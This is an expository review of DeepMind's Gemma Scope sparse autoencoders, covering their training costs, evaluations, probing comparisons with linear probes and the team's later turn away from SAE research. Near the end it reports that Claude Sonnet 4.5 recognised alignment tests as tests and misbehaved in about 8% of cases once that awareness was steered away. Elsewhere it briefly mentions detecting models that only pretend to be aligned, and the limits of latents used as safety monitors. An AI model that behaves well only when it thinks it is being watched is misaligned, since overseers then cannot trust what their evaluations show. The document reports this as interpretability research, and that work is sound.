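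The team tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Whether it improved interpretability depended on how the team averaged the automated scores. A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired, the new penalty tended to score higher than the standard one, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. They argued for the weighted average because an SAE could otherwise score well by having many trivial latents for word pairs, even if its reconstructions depended on a few uninterpretable ones.

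They were unsure whether the repair was an improvement. They had not tested it on practical tasks, and it might split one unreadable frequent latent into several unreadable rarer ones. The frequent latents might also have represented something real that nobody had learned to interpret.

There is now good evidence for that last possibility. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan, removed from Gemma 2 2B's activations all the directions that one SAE's frequent latents covered. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned almost no frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The frequent latents therefore come from something in the model's activations, not from a quirk of training. Many also form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents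 to represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative. A penalty on frequency would discourage the SAE from representing such quantities, even if the scores went up.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because it has slightly better fidelity and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. They trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

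| Gemma 2 model | Widths at all three sites of every layer | Further widths, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| 2B (26 layers) | 16K and 65K | every doubling up to 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B (42 layers) | 16K and 131K | every doubling up to 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B (46 layers) | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B, chat version | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

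Full coverage of the two smaller models alone accounts for 408 SAEs (68 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths), which is the source of the figure "more than 400". The team released several versions of each with different L0, bringing the total to over 2,000. The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. The team trained each of the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, each of the widest on 16 billion, and each of the rest on 8 billion.

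The team also trained transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the whole sublayer. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the MLP SAEs did, the opposite of an earlier result on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including an error in one of the implementations.

Most earlier work on modern models had used the residual stream at a single layer. That is enough to find latents and steer with them, but circuit analysis traces how latents in one layer produce latents in later ones, so it requires an SAE at every step of the computation. The team thought circuit analysis of larger models might be necessary to explain what happens when a model reasons step by step or learns from examples in its prompt.

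The team gave the weights away because few researchers outside industry could afford to train hundreds of SAEs, which need far more compute than a steering vector or a linear probe. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained large SAEs on their own closed models, so outsiders could not build on that work. The team released Gemma Scope under a licence that allows any use with attribution, with tutorials and an interactive demo on the website Neuronpedia.

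### What it cost

The team computed the language models' activations once and saved them to disk. At a typical site in Gemma 2 9B, an activation is a vector of 3,584 numbers, and each number takes four bytes. For 8 billion tokens this comes to

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or about 104 TiB

which matches the "about 100TiB" that Lieberum and colleagues report. All the saved activations together took up about 20 PiB. Storing them for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than computing them once more, and it let the team retrain SAEs with different settings whenever it wanted.

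Reading the data fast enough was harder. Because SAEs are small, eight of Google's TPU v3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, even for an SAE with 131,072 latents. At that speed, a single training run reads about 1.2 GiB per second. The team therefore set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to many training runs at the same time.

There are two published figures for the computing power. The announcement gives about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and the paper gives over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

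- Gemma 2 9B: 6 × 9 billion parameters × 8 trillion tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations, of which 15% is 6.5 × 10²².
- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations, of which 20% is 6.3 × 10²².

The two figures are consistent. The first excludes the compute used to run the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B was trained on, so the compute for Gemma Scope was somewhat below 15% of the total used to produce Gemma 2 9B.

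### The team's own evaluations

Lieberum and colleagues noted that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality, and mostly reported fidelity. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0. The widest SAE is not necessarily the best choice, though, because its extra latents may split or combine old features instead of capturing new ones, as in Smith's example of the coloured shapes. Others can study this using the series of SAEs with doubling widths at one layer of each smaller model. As width grew, most latents fired less often, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained.

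To see whether SAEs for a base model also work on its chat version, the team had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies and tested both kinds of SAE on them. Inserting the base model's SAEs raised the loss almost as little as inserting those trained on the chat model, but the base SAEs did worse on a direct measure of reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. The comparison also favored the base SAEs because, as Smith and colleagues later pointed out, the chat SAEs had been trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, not on the chat model's replies.

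The SAEs performed best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They probably did worst on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. Researchers who use Gemma Scope to study a model's behaviour in other languages will probably miss more.

### What outside researchers did with it

Sun and colleagues used Gemma Scope's coverage of every layer to follow frequently active latents through Gemma 2 2B. In the early layers, many of these latents track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Near the output, some promote words that start with a particular letter. One latent at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 output tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R.

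Some pairs of latents in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. In each passage, steering with the pair moved the model's writing towards whatever its latents had marked there. An AI judge found the result unclear in 4% of cases when it compared the writing with examples from the same passage, but in 71% when the examples came from other passages. This is a problem for the usual method of interpreting a latent, which relies on passages from many sources.

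*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses the full coverage, to compute guaranteed bounds on how faithful the SAEs are at all 26 layers of the same model. It finds that the gap widens with depth. The bounds are looser than for a smooth GPT-2 transcoder, which the paper attributes to JumpReLU's jump. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) instead trained their own JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2, using 195,000 clinical questions and answers. Restricting the training data to medicine let the SAEs explain up to 20% more of the variance in the activations.

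Gemma Scope has also become a standard baseline for new SAE designs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares its method with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16K and 32K latents, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes Gemma Scope SAEs in an evaluation on 113 classification tasks. The amount of training data differs greatly in such comparisons. The new SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* were trained on 28.7 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's were trained on at least 4 billion, about 140 times as many. A new design that performs worse than Gemma Scope under these conditions may only need more training. Both papers also use layer 12 of the 2B model, so such comparisons benefit from the free weights but hardly need SAEs at every layer.

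*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists JumpReLU and TopK as the most commonly reported designs for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. It warns that results vary with the metric and that nobody should treat them as "established rules". It names Gemma Scope and its successor as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters, although the 2024 release covers only three layers of the 27B model.

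## How the team tested the investment and explained it afterwards

By early 2025 the team had two new SAE designs and more than 400 public SAEs, but it didn't know whether SAEs could beat simpler methods on a task that mattered. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published the results of a project testing this. They also announced that the team would stop prioritizing basic research on SAEs.

### A task that doesn't mention interpretability

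Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. By this time Smith and colleagues doubted that such a list exists, and they thought that SAEs in their current form were far from recovering one. They still had the more modest hope that an imperfect tool might help people find out, for example, whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. They reasoned that they could test this hope early, because if SAEs will one day serve such ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible on a task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs only came close to other methods, as long as they did so in a clearly different way.

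The team wanted an objectively scored task that other people cared about and that might suit SAEs, so it chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A prompt counted as harmful if it asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The rival method was the linear probe, which learns from labelled examples and can use every number in the activation. The team therefore expected it to do better on prompts like those in its training data. But using every number might also let the probe learn accidental patterns that fail out of distribution (OOD), on prompts of a different kind. The team guessed that a probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and would therefore generalise better.

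The experiment used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, and also wrote harmless prompts that contained alarming text but asked for something innocent. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included disguises that were not in the training data.

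### Linear probes against SAE probes

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data, which surprised the team.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe using around 20 latents could fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind. On the out-of-distribution data, it did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

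Smith and colleagues wondered whether the problem lay in their own SAEs, because they had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary documents instead of the chat model's replies. They trained new SAEs on real chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. The two approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

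A further test separated the quality of the SAE from the restriction to a few latents. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation and measured how much AUROC they lost compared with probes on the original:

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on test data of the same kind | Loss on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
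| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

At an OOD loss of 0.048, the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order, instead of one in a thousand. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the linear probe needed on unfamiliar prompts, and fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

SAEs helped the team find flaws in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and similar formatting differences before the final comparison. The cleanup probably helped the linear probes too, since they might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns, so the published scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

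### Why the SAE probes fell short

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe. It may also be a vague concept that depends on the values of whoever labels the data, though the linear probes' success on new datasets makes this less likely. Or the concept may be simple, but the SAEs may distort the relevant features or miss some of them, which better training could in principle fix.

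The remaining explanation, which undermines the original prediction, is that an SAE may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones. If so, a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the meaningful ones. The question-mark latent, for example, was easy to interpret but useless as a sign of harm. Researchers could remove such latents by hand, but the team had in effect already done this when it cleaned the data.

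A commenter on the post thought the comparison was inherently unfair. A latent is computed almost linearly from the activation, so a sparse SAE probe can learn little that a linear probe can't. The model's own concept may also differ slightly from the one in the labels, and an SAE that captured the model's version would score lower as a result. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse, as a better test of whether an SAE finds the concepts a model uses. The team, however, had asked whether SAEs help with a task that people already want done.

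### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. Rajamanoharan was a co-author and Nanda the main senior author, so the study was not independent of the DeepMind team. It used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

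For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared it with five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common form of linear probe. They chose the method that did best on validation data and only then looked at its test score, because if they had tried many SAEs and reported whichever did best on the test data, some would have won by luck. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the methods they could choose from raised the test score.

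With plentiful, balanced data, adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. The procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, so the fall can only have come from those. On these tasks, the SAE probes scored best on validation data but, on average, did worse on test data than the methods they replaced.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and randomly mislabelled up to half of the examples. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. They also tested eight tasks on changed data, for example in another language, and logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probes, as in the harmful-intent study.

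One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. When they tested the phrase in 15 languages, the latent activated most strongly on English and not at all on French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was correct for the English text on which people would normally check it. A readable latent can therefore be narrower than its label suggests, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a safety monitor.

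Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology-related task. They had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they also let the baseline learn which tokens in the prompt to attend to, that share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent benefit had come from reading the whole prompt.

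The study also used SAEs to find problems in the data. One latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of those labels were wrong. Logistic regression could find the same errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop. The researchers could also find this pattern with the baseline, by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

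In the result most relevant to the team's 2024 work, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 2B, from the 2023 ReLU baseline to Gated, JumpReLU and later designs. Probes built on newer designs did slightly better under normal conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant, so a year of better reconstruction had produced no clear gain in probing. The researchers cautioned that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might give probes just a mild advantage.

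SAEs had also performed poorly in other practical uses. Farrell, Lau and Conmy found in 2024 that intervening on SAE latents was worse than existing methods at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at steering models.

### Whether interpretability predicts usefulness

Throughout 2024 the team had also checked that people or language models could explain its SAEs' latents. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE's interpretability score predicts how well it can steer a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs (including Gated and JumpReLU) and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability automatically, much as the DeepMind team had done with Gemini Flash. To measure steering, they had a language model judge whether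 the output contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and had disappeared by an L0 of about 520.

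Many latents have little effect on what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues next selected latents that strongly changed how confident the model was about the next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of a maximum of 2. It also reduced the correlation to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the poor steering results for SAEs may therefore come from choosing the wrong latents, but readable descriptions don't help to choose the right ones. The study used automatic scores and only one layer of each model. Wang and colleagues still consider SAE explanations valuable for other purposes, such as filtering data.

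### How the team explained the investment

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening" but said these alone did not justify a change of direction. They decided to change direction because they also had other negative results, SAEs had known defects, and there were few convincing successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines.

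The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs was most justified by the hope that they would transform everything else people wanted to do with interpretability. That now seemed less likely, so the team speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". They planned instead to compare models before and after further training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason step by step.

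The team expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not claim that they are useless or that everyone should abandon them. It said that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. But it wanted future work to concentrate much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which it had used to justify both of its 2024 designs. It preferred research that takes a known defect, works out its cause and checks whether a change removes it.

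### What a strong baseline counts against

In an exchange copied into the comments on the post, Sam Marks, who had earlier questioned the Gated SAE's auxiliary term, argued that the team's conclusion was too narrow. He wrote that when an ordinary method beats an SAE, it mainly shows that the task needs interpretability less than people thought. He counted linear probes as ordinary methods if people use them only to classify, without examining what the probes have learned. If the winning baseline is itself an interpretability technique, he thought credit should shift from SAEs to another part of the field.

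Marks also doubted that sparse probing tests the quality of an SAE, because even a perfect decomposition into readable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. He preferred tests that rely partly on a person's understanding. In one of his own studies, researchers had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They identified and removed the latents related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting certain words had since turned out to work well on this task, which made the demonstration weaker.

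Nanda replied that the probing result was only one factor in the decision, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. He would have accepted an SAE that came a close second, but thought a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks's argument applies well to the sparse probes, which may have failed because they were restricted to a few latents. It doesn't explain the loss of 0.048 on reconstructions. Those probes were ordinary linear ones, and the only change was that the activations had passed through an SAE, so that loss is evidence against SAEs in particular.

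### The later accounts

The team judged its 2024 work more harshly in late 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes "significant tactical errors" and says that progress would have been much faster if the team had measured it on practical tasks. The team could improve its reconstruction scores without learning what the improvement was useful for.

The team wrote that it had learned little about its central question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, which appeared in October 2023. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) extended this to the first half of 2024, which includes the Gated SAE work, and referred to "pretty mediocre metrics". According to Nanda, this changed when the team stopped asking whether it was on track to decompose a model completely and started asking what it could do with SAEs. It found them "actually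 pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but linear probes and steering vectors were better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reinforced this view. The model showed no misbehaviour in alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team says in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. Another footnote cites contrary evidence from a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not on English text alone.

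One commenter, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The team had foreseen the need for the test and called for comparisons with fair baselines in its 2024 list of open problems. But it had also expected sparse probes to generalise better, and only an experiment could show that this was wrong. Another commenter worried that demanding practical results steers researchers away from major discoveries whose uses nobody can predict. The team conceded that this might be true and wanted part of the field to continue with basic science.

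The disappointment went beyond SAEs. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead" because he no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

### Gemma Scope 2

The team nevertheless released a much larger set of SAEs in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team had lowered the priority of basic SAE research but still hoped the tools would be useful to others.

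*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reflects some of what the team had learned. It provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every model, including the largest. The team fine-tuned the tools for the chat models on those models' actual replies. They also used a stronger form of the frequency penalty, which eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and trained some tools on several layers at once to help researchers trace longer computations.

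McDougall and colleagues write that their views have changed over the past year. They are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited" about new SAE designs. They still see no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. In their new list of open problems, they again ask for practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.
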